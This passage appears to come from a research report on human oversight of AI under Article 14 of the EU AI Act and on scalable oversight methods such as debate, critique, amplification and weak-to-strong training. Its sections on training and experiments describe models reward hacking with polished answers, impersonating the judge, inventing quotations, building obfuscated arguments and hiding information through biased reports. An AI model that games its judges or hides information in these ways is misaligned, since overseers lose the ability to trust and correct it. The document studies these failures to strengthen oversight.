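When 5% of outputs are wrong, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even an overseer who leaves 96% of the correct outputs alone, and is not especially careless, makes many mistaken overrides. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of errors the overseer corrects and f the share of correct outputs she spoils, checking reduces the number of errors only if e × h > (1 − e) × f. At a 5% error rate, h has to be more than 19 times f. An overseer who corrects 60% of the errors therefore has to spoil less than about 3.2% of the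 correct outputs, and one who spoils 4% has to correct more than 76% of the errors.

The table shows variations on the example. Unless the first column gives a different value, the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the overseer checks every output, corrects 60% of the errors and introduces errors into 4% of the correct outputs.

| Situation | Errors with no overseer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
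|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| A worse system, with 200 errors | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| A better system, with 20 errors | 20 | 12 | 39 | 47 |
| Overseer spoils only 2% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Overseer checks only 200 flagged outputs, which include 40 of the errors | 50 | 24 | 6 | 32 |

The same overseer greatly improves results with the worse system but makes them worse with the better one. The original system does best when the overseer checks fewer outputs, provided that the flagging works.

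Article 14 is concerned with the harm errors do, but counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In the starting case, the overseer prevents 30 errors of one kind and causes 38 of another. She does more good than harm if the errors she prevents are on average at least 1.3 times as harmful as those she causes. That may well be true for a system that detects tumours, where a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary second scan. But a recruiter who wrongly moves a good applicant down the list harms that applicant about as much as the tool would have by making the same mistake.

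The example also shows why measuring override rates takes so much time. To distinguish a 4% override rate from the 3.2% at which the overseer breaks even, researchers need to estimate it to within roughly 0.8 percentage points, which requires about 2,300 judgements on correct outputs. At two minutes each, these judgements take over 75 hours of overseers' time for one design.

### What the studies find

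Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), some of these limit decisions made entirely by machines, as the EU's data protection law does, and others stress human discretion, as a Canadian directive does. Green argues that such rules take for granted that people can oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests that they often cannot. Authorities can then use a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person in charge of checking it.

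Green reviewed policies and existing research but did not run an experiment on overseers. The broadest experimental evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse than the better of the two in tasks that involved decisions, and did better in tasks that involved creating content. It also did worse than the better of the two where the AI outperformed the people, and surpassed both where the people outperformed the AI.

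The pattern resembles the 1,000-output example, in which the overseer improved the weak system and worsened the strong one. A better model can make the overseer less useful without making the final result worse. In the table above, the overseer does more damage to the better system than to the original one, yet total errors still fall from 58 to 47. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in concluding that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis compares each combination with its own best member and does not follow one system as it improves.

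Another reason for caution in applying the meta-analysis to Article 14 is that in many of the experiments, people made every decision with advice from an AI, which is a different job from watching a system and stepping in occasionally. The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy, not whether people prevented the rare, serious harms that Article 14 addresses.

Experiments on automation bias test how people perform when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 images. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions,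 but still rated only 46% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right. No group worked unaided, so the study does not give the radiologists' error rate without AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. The trial was small and did not test untrained doctors, so it cannot show how badly they would have done. It does show that errors in AI recommendations can mislead even doctors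 trained to evaluate them critically, which is a concern because Article 14 relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

The evidence from public administration is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suspected that a recent childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination, had made the civil servants more careful.

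These results are compatible with the ones from medicine. The Dutch experiments tested whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser who says the same thing, while the medical experiments tested whether wrong advice misleads people. A caseworker may follow bad advice equally often whether it comes from a machine or a human. Whether wrong advice misleads people matters more for Article 14, because the overseer's task is to catch wrong outputs, whatever the reason she might accept them.

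### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Overseers of AI agents often have to approve actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, instead of judging a recommendation. Amodei and colleagues worried about the number of approval requests, and data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest they were right. By default, the agent asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests.

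The 93% figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because perfectly attentive users would approve just as many requests if 93% of them were harmless. Researchers would have to know how many harmful actions users let through, which approval data from ordinary use cannot show. One way to find out is to plant harmful actions, as Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less.

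Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that people change how they oversee an AI agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step towards watching and stepping in, which the draft standard calls continuous monitoring. It is unknown whether they catch more harmful actions this way. A programmer supervising her own agent also differs from an employee assigned by a deployer to oversee a high-risk system, because she can judge the code and bears the consequences of mistakes herself.

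### How design, training and workload change the result

In experiments, overseers' performance varies with their experience, workload and information, sometimes by a wide margin. The critics are right that assigning a person to oversee a system guarantees very little, but these results do not show that oversight must fail. Sterz and colleagues try to explain the variation by setting out four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risks effectively.

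An overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A recruiter lacks it if her changes to the ranking disappear when a manager opens the file. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to respond. She needs self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, which she may lack if she is exhausted or has stopped paying attention. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, because someone who does not want to reduce the risk will not use her power to do so. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person understands the system and can control it, but does not work as a safeguard.

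All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough for a particular system. Their account therefore cannot replace measurement, but it helps to identify the cause of poor experimental results. If overseers miss errors because the screen hides the relevant CV passages, better training will not help much. If they notice errors but are afraid to depart from the recommendation, the cause is how the organisation treats them.

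Most of the factors that Sterz and colleagues list affect more than one condition. Training can improve all four, particularly if it exposes overseers to the kinds of errors they will meet. Exhaustion weakens attention and self-control. Time pressure limits how much an overseer can find out, and if she has only a moment to override an output, it also takes away her power to act. Accountability may make her look more carefully, but if she must write a report only when she overrides the system, she has a reason not to override it.

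Role conflict is a particular problem in hiring. The recruiter who checks the tool for unfair treatment usually also has to find the best candidates quickly. These two tasks conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The bank could assign the fairness check to a colleague who is not responsible for filling the post.

Changes to a system's design can also help. In experiments that Sterz and colleagues cite, people who had to think through a case themselves before deciding were less likely to be led by the system's output, though they also liked such systems less. Another method has the system offer a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses that answer without human input. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people chose more accurately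 from such a set than from all the options. The flagging in the 1,000-output example similarly directs the overseer's attention to the cases where she is most likely to be useful.

Results with job applications are similar. In *Check the Box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues asked people to preselect applicants using an AI dashboard. Telling participants about possible system errors made them check the information more thoroughly, but telling them they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose better-suited applicants. Vendors of hiring tools are therefore likely to improve oversight more by warning recruiters about specific known weaknesses than by reminding them that the final decision is theirs.

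Deployers control many of these remedies, but Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias on providers. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division because the bias arises at the deployer, where people work under deadlines. The vendor can get good results when it tests its screen with well-rested recruiters, and the bank can then assign one tired employee to 400 applications. The bank's own duties under Article 26 do not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

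Green's stricter remedy would require an authority to have evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so. Article 14 does not expressly require such evidence, although a court could read the word "effectively" as requiring it. If the final standard keeps a serious test for automation bias, providers that follow it will have to produce at least some of this evidence before they sell their systems.

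## How scalable oversight trains models on work people cannot judge

Random mistakes by a judge during training mostly weaken the training signal, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make repeatedly.

Suppose a company trains a model to answer tax questions, and a judge either approves each answer (a reward of 1) or rejects it (a reward of 0). The model can answer plainly and show its reasoning and doubts, or it can focus on sounding certain. The numbers below are hypothetical.

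| Style | Share of answers that are right | Judge approves if right | Judge approves if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 70% | 20% | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 |
| Polished | 40% | 90% | 80% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84 |

Training favours the polished style because it gets higher rewards. The expected reward, which is the average over many answers, climbs from 0.50 towards 0.84 while the share of right answers falls from 60% to 40%. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model was improving. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in real models at Google DeepMind.

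If p is the share of right answers, a the approval rate for right answers and b the approval rate for wrong ones, the expected reward is p × a + (1 − p) × b, which equals b + p × (a − b). Greater accuracy therefore raises the reward only to the extent that a exceeds b. For polished answers the difference is 0.1, so raising their accuracy from 40% to 60% would add 0.02 to the reward.

Most methods of scalable oversight try to widen the difference between a and b, the shares of right and wrong answers the judge approves, by giving the judge help from a model. If that help let the judge approve 85% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones, regardless of style, plain answers would receive an average reward of 0.59 and polished ones 0.46. The same training procedure would then favour plain answers.

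### Critiques that help the judge

The simplest way to help the judge is to have a critic model read a question and an answer and write down what is wrong with the answer. The judge reads all three texts, decides whether the criticism holds, and rates the answer. Ordinary preference training then uses the rating as its signal.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an arithmetic example in which a model claims that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629. The critic objects that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, so the judge has to redo only one column. In another example, a model describes the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critic objects that the answer should mention a video game. A judge who only skimmed the story can check this critique in seconds by looking for the word "Minecraft".

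Saunders and colleagues trained their critic model to imitate critiques they had collected from people. They also trained it to answer the original questions and to predict whether an answer has flaws and whether a critique is valid. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) also applied preference training to their critic, using mistakes in computer code.

Critique works only if checking an objection is easier than judging the whole answer, which is often true because confirming a bug is easier than finding one. But a model may recognize that an answer is bad without being able to explain the flaw, and measurements by Saunders and colleagues suggest that this happens even with large models. A critic can also invent flaws, and McAleese and colleagues warn that imaginary bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In the tax example,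 real objections lower b, the approval rate for wrong answers, but invented ones lower a, the approval rate for right answers.

### Debate

A judge who cannot assess an answer may be unable to assess an objection to it either. Another model could then criticise the objection. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) rests on the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the answer itself. Debate turns such a chain of objections into a contest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the procedure as follows:

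1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may agree.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose two debaters are asked where a judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither debater expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If both debaters argue well, the judge does not have to compare every destination herself, because an opponent with a better suggestion would have made it.

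Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that expects a capable opponent does best by answering honestly. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

A short debate can also settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work through. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when the true figure is 78,498. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

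Irving and colleagues describe the gain from debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge who checks answers without a debate can supervise problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can supervise every problem in PSPACE. This class is probably far larger than NP and contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, because no practical model will solve all such problems.

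People are also less reliable than the ideal judge in the proof. They tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may lose track of a long exchange. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges or limiting debate to topics that people judge well. Training could also go wrong if both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer need to, and then lose to a model that starts lying again.

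Irving and colleagues admit that training models to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. The safeguard is that one debater must lose when the other wins, so each gains by exposing the other's lies. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would make things worse, because nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it, and the two could agree on the same lie.

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training runs, one model plays two roles, a generator that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that attacks the solution. A weaker model, which does not change during training, acts as judge. It gives eight verdicts on each exchange, and if six of them favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic has to keep within a word limit. Without one, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts.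 Debate can therefore suffer from reward hacking too.

### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has publicly identified. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number has factors. The dishonest debater denies this, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without making progress on factoring the number, a task beyond any known computer. If it picks one at random to dispute,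 the dishonest debater splits that range again.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge would see through this trick, because finding factors is obviously harder than testing whether there are any. They found subtler versions when people debated physics problems. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After ten such claims about a wrong answer, the chance that all ten are true is only about 1 in 1,000, if the claims are independent. Several of them are almost certainly false, but nobody knows which ones.

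To the judge, the result looks much like an honest argument. If a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and she checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise she sees 20 correct steps, as she would if the argument were sound. An honest debater who says there must be an error somewhere sounds the same as a dishonest one who says so about a correct argument.

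A debate would hardly be necessary if the judge could check every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. The judge reads only a small part of the argument, but the debaters must write out all of it in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how every piece of the code works and why.

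### The prover-estimator reply

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its argument into claims. Its opponent, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim and marks the estimate as too high or too low.

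A simplified version with a single round shows why this helps. Suppose the prover defends a wrong answer with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one claim and says its estimate is too low, and the judge checks the claim. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, since 90% is 0.1 short of certainty, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average is also zero if the prover says the estimate is too high.

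If all ten claims are true and the estimator still gives each one 90%, the prover says each estimate is too low and gains 0.1 every time. The estimator therefore loses when it doubts a sound argument but not when it doubts a flawed one, even though it never locates the flaw.

The full protocol repeats this over several rounds, splitting the chosen claim into smaller ones each time, and the judge checks only the last one. Before that, the prover earns rewards by showing that the estimator's new estimates are inconsistent with its earlier ones. These rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses. The prover also earns a reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw based on the estimator's initial probability, so a wrong answer to which the estimator gives a low probability earns little on average.

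Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can stop a dishonest prover from winning while using computing power comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about individual claims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

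For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to undermine the whole proof. The protocol may reject such a proof even if it is correct and both models assess it as correct, because the protocol cannot distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones.

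Stability also determines how much training the prover-estimator method takes. With three rounds of ten claims each, an opponent that chose claims at random would need about 10³ = 1,000 debates to find a hidden flaw. For arguments with a ρ of 4, the method needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to produce a useful signal.

Even for stable arguments, the guarantee concerns the average reward over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The computation the estimator needs rises steeply with the number of claims per round, so that number must stay small. The current form of the result dates from July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in a way that did not work.

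### Judges who err and debaters who select

These proofs also assume that the judge decides the final, narrow question correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. It points out that earlier theory mostly analysed debaters who already know the judge's standards, while in training the models have to learn those standards from the verdicts.

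In ordinary online learning, a model makes predictions and then sees the labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a good learning method eventually makes mistakes about 1% of the time. Debate is more sensitive to wrong feedback. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that a model can learn with d mistakes if the judge never errs, but if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the model makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. If d is 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause roughly 200 mistakes. These are worst cases and may not be typical, but they show that even a small error rate among judges can do harm.

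*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) observes that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can often win with many different sets of true statements and can choose among them for other reasons. For example, a model arguing correctly that a contract is valid could pick the true points that also make a particular supplier look good. In the paper's formal example, a debater has to report probabilities and the opponent can punish only sizeable errors, so the debater can pass on information unrelated to the question by always skewing its reports slightly in one direction. Each report reveals little, but the total grows with the number of rounds. The paper suggests comparing reports across several rounds, since a persistent bias is easier to spot than a bias in a single report.

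### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes amplification, in which a person constructs an answer with a model's help instead of assessing an answer that a model has already given, as the judge does in debate. The person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones, the current model answers these, and the person combines the results. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer straight away. The improved model can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

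*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the notation Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with access to a model M. The simplest form of amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The training signal is therefore an answer to copy, whereas in debate it is a win or a loss.

Suppose a person wants to check whether a 500-page contract contradicts itself and always splits a question into five. After four cycles, the answer depends on 5⁴ = 625 small questions, but the person never has to look at more than five partial answers at once. Because human time is limited, developers can also train models to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, as Irving and colleagues describe.

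Errors can build up in the same way. Suppose each of the smallest answers is right 98% of the time, the person needs five correct answers to reach each correct result, and she cannot spot the wrong ones. Answers are then right about 90% of the time one level up, 60% at the next level, and 8% at the level after that. This example is pessimistic, because people often notice when partial answers do not fit together. Some questions are also hard to split. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer for reasons they could not break down into steps that a layperson could check. They also expect obfuscated arguments to limit amplification as well as debate.

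*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which keeps the reward model of ordinary preference training and uses earlier AI systems to improve the feedback it learns from. As *AI Alignment* describes it, developers train an initial agent, A₀, on human feedback alone. A₀ then helps people evaluate the next agent, A₁, which helps them evaluate A₂.

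For example, A₀ might learn to check whether a quotation appears in a source, which anybody can verify. People could use A₀ to judge whether A₁ summarises a set of studies accurately, and then use A₁'s summaries of the relevant studies to judge whether A₂ has designed a sensible experiment. At each stage, their ratings train a reward model, and the new agent learns to score well on it.

In this design, earlier agents help people evaluate work, whereas in amplification they supply parts of the answer. The design assumes that, at every stage, evaluating work with help is easier than doing it. If A₁ has learned to write summaries that only look accurate, people may reward A₂ for experiments based on misleading evidence. A reward model can also be accurate on outputs it has seen but wrong about the new kinds of output a model keeps producing during training.

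### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training aims to produce a model that does a task better than its judge, without trying to improve the judge's verdicts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested whether this is possible. No superhuman model was available, so the study used a small model in place of the human judge and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

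They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task, such as choosing the best move in a chess puzzle. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's performance, called the strong ceiling, indicates how well the large model can do with perfect supervision.

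Researchers hope that the large model already has the ability from pre-training and the labels only need to point it to the right task. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether code does what the user wanted. Labels that are right 80% of the time may be enough to direct it to that question. But the model may instead copy the supervisor, mistakes included, because training rewards matching the labels. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried adding a term to the training objective that makes the large model more confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels.

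They measure success by the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the large model covers:

Performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 72, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 90. The performance gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 12/30 = 40%. A value of 100% would mean that the large model did as well with the small model's labels as with correct ones, and 0% would mean that it did no better than the small model.

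The percentage does not show how large the gap was. Scores of 60, 61.2 and 63 also give 40%, although the large model gained only 1.2 points. Kenton and colleagues use a similar measure for debate and report 45%, or about two percentage points of accuracy. Their lower reference point is a model trained with ordinary AI feedback, so their figure is not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

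*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the share recovered falls steadily as the gap between supervisor and model widens, which is worrying for a method meant for models far beyond their judges. Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. Their large models were trained on a lot of text by people who can do the tasks, but nobody has written down examples of superhuman skill. Future models may also be very good at predicting human judgements, which would make it easier for them to copy human errors. Developers could not calculate the share recovered for a superhuman task, because no one would have the correct labels needed to set the ceiling.

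### What each method assumes

| Method | Training signal | What the judge must be able to do | What the models must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A rating that takes objections into account | Tell a valid objection from an invented one | Able to put flaws into words |
| Debate | A win or a loss | Decide the last narrow dispute | Evenly matched, and better at exposing lies than at defending them |
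| Prover-estimator debate | The size and direction of errors in the estimates | Check one small claim correctly | Able to find a stable argument for a right answer |
| Amplification | An answer to imitate | Split questions and combine answers | Reliable on the easier questions |
| Recursive reward modelling | A score from a reward model | Evaluate work with an earlier agent's help | Reliable as helpers at every stage |
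| Weak-to-strong training | Labels that contain errors | Be right often enough to indicate the task | Already capable of the task |

A developer would want to check these assumptions before relying on them, but that is hard on tasks that nobody can judge. Sandwiching therefore tests them on tasks that some people can judge. Cotra proposed this experimental design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into a research agenda.

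### Sandwiching

Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less reliable than experts, so the model is sandwiched between the two groups. Laypeople seeking sound medical advice from a model fit this design. The participants do the task using the method the researchers want to test, without consulting the experts. The researchers then compare the results with the experts' answers and, if the participants did badly, revise the method and try again.

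Suppose the participants score 55 alone, the model scores 65 alone, the two together score 75, and the experts score 90. The participants need to beat 65, not just their own 55, because they could reach 65 by copying the model. Their joint score of 75 means the method helped them correct some of the model's mistakes, but they are still 15 points short of the experts.

Researchers use the experts' answers only to score the result. If an expert told participants when to distrust the model, for instance, the experiment would no longer resemble a situation without experts. Sandwiching cannot prove that a method will work when nobody knows the answers, because a model that knows more than any expert may fail in different ways from one whose mistakes experts can recognise. Weak-to-strong experiments follow the same logic but use a weaker model as the supervisor instead of people. This makes them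 cheaper and quicker to run, but they leave open how human judges would behave.

### No operator, stop function or product

None of these methods needs an operator or a stop function, and a company could use all of them on a model it never releases.

Much of the oversight machinery is also no longer used once training ends. Irving and colleagues explain that a trained debater can state its answer without an opponent or a judge. After amplification, only the model that answers questions is needed, not the models that split questions and check answers. The reward model and the weak supervisor are not used after training either. If the bank's hiring tool ran on a model trained through debate, the recruiter would see a ranking but could not read the debates that shaped it.

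Developers can still keep some of these techniques in a product. A critic could point out weaknesses in the hiring tool's assessment of a CV. Irving and colleagues also mention that debaters could simulate a debate before answering. Such a feature might help an overseer, but including it would be a product design decision, separate from how the model was trained. Irving and colleagues place alignment in the training phase because a model's behaviour and incentives are difficult to repair afterwards.

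## What experiments on scalable oversight have found

Most experiments on scalable oversight test debate or critique, and most measure only whether the method helps the judge pick the right answer more often. A few also train a model on the judge's verdicts, which is the intended use of these methods. Experiments also differ in why the judge needs help. Some involve a knowledge gap, where the models have facts the judge lacks, such as a text only they can read. Others involve a reasoning gap, where the judge sees everything relevant but is worse than the models at working out the answer.

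### Training a model through debate

The best evidence that debate improves training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the test problems on its own. It could read each problem and solution in full, so its disadvantage was in reasoning. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

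That comparison run reached 77.3% accuracy, a rough ceiling for the other methods. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with ordinary AI feedback, in which the judge read the solution, and at 74.7% with debate. As training went on, accuracy fell with ordinary AI feedback but stayed close to its best level with debate. This difference matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because on a task without known answers a developer could not see the peak and might well train past it.

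Under ordinary AI feedback, the model learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model did not learn to do this in the debate runs. But the critic, which was told to confirm correct solutions, learned to almost never concede, because it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

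Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solutions it attacked, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy recovered almost to the normal judge's level. An extra round can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, although here it also led the solver to use capital letters and accusations.

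A similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues went worse. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems at the start, which they think is why Wells and colleagues artificially restricted its reasoning. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) warns that model judges working from instructions alone are easy to exploit when their verdicts on mathematics are used as rewards.

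Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to be trained too. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having a model write 50 solutions to each question and favouring the ones that a weaker model judge scored highest. On programming questions, this raised the judge's scores but made the solutions worse when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this, but favouring the most damaging critiques did not clearly help further. On formal mathematical proofs, letting the solver reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

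Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary runs, in which a critic that did not train alongside the solver did no better than ordinary AI feedback. The two results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic might help only once the solver has learned to get past an untrained one, and its method may not have brought the solver to that point. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

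All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and debate may do worse on tasks without them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related doubt about methods that split a hard question into easier ones. Experts may still disagree in their judgement of some pieces, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Splitting the question helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

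### Debates judged by models

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when only the debaters could read the passage that the questions were about, which gave them more knowledge than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported that this advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, which suggests that debate had helped partly by giving the judge evidence from the passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 paper led by Kenton, found smaller gains in mathematics, programming and logic, where the debaters were better than the judge at reasoning.

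Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate if the judge tends to agree with whoever is talking. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a GPT-4 Turbo judge with no extra training sided with the lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. The researchers therefore trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments. They then trained debaters to win against copies of themselves, which made the judge more accurate.

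Elasky and colleagues removed some of these complications by letting each model argue for the answer it preferred and letting the judge see everything. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The stronger model was sometimes far more capable than its judge, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. The researchers evaluated answers and did not train any of the models.

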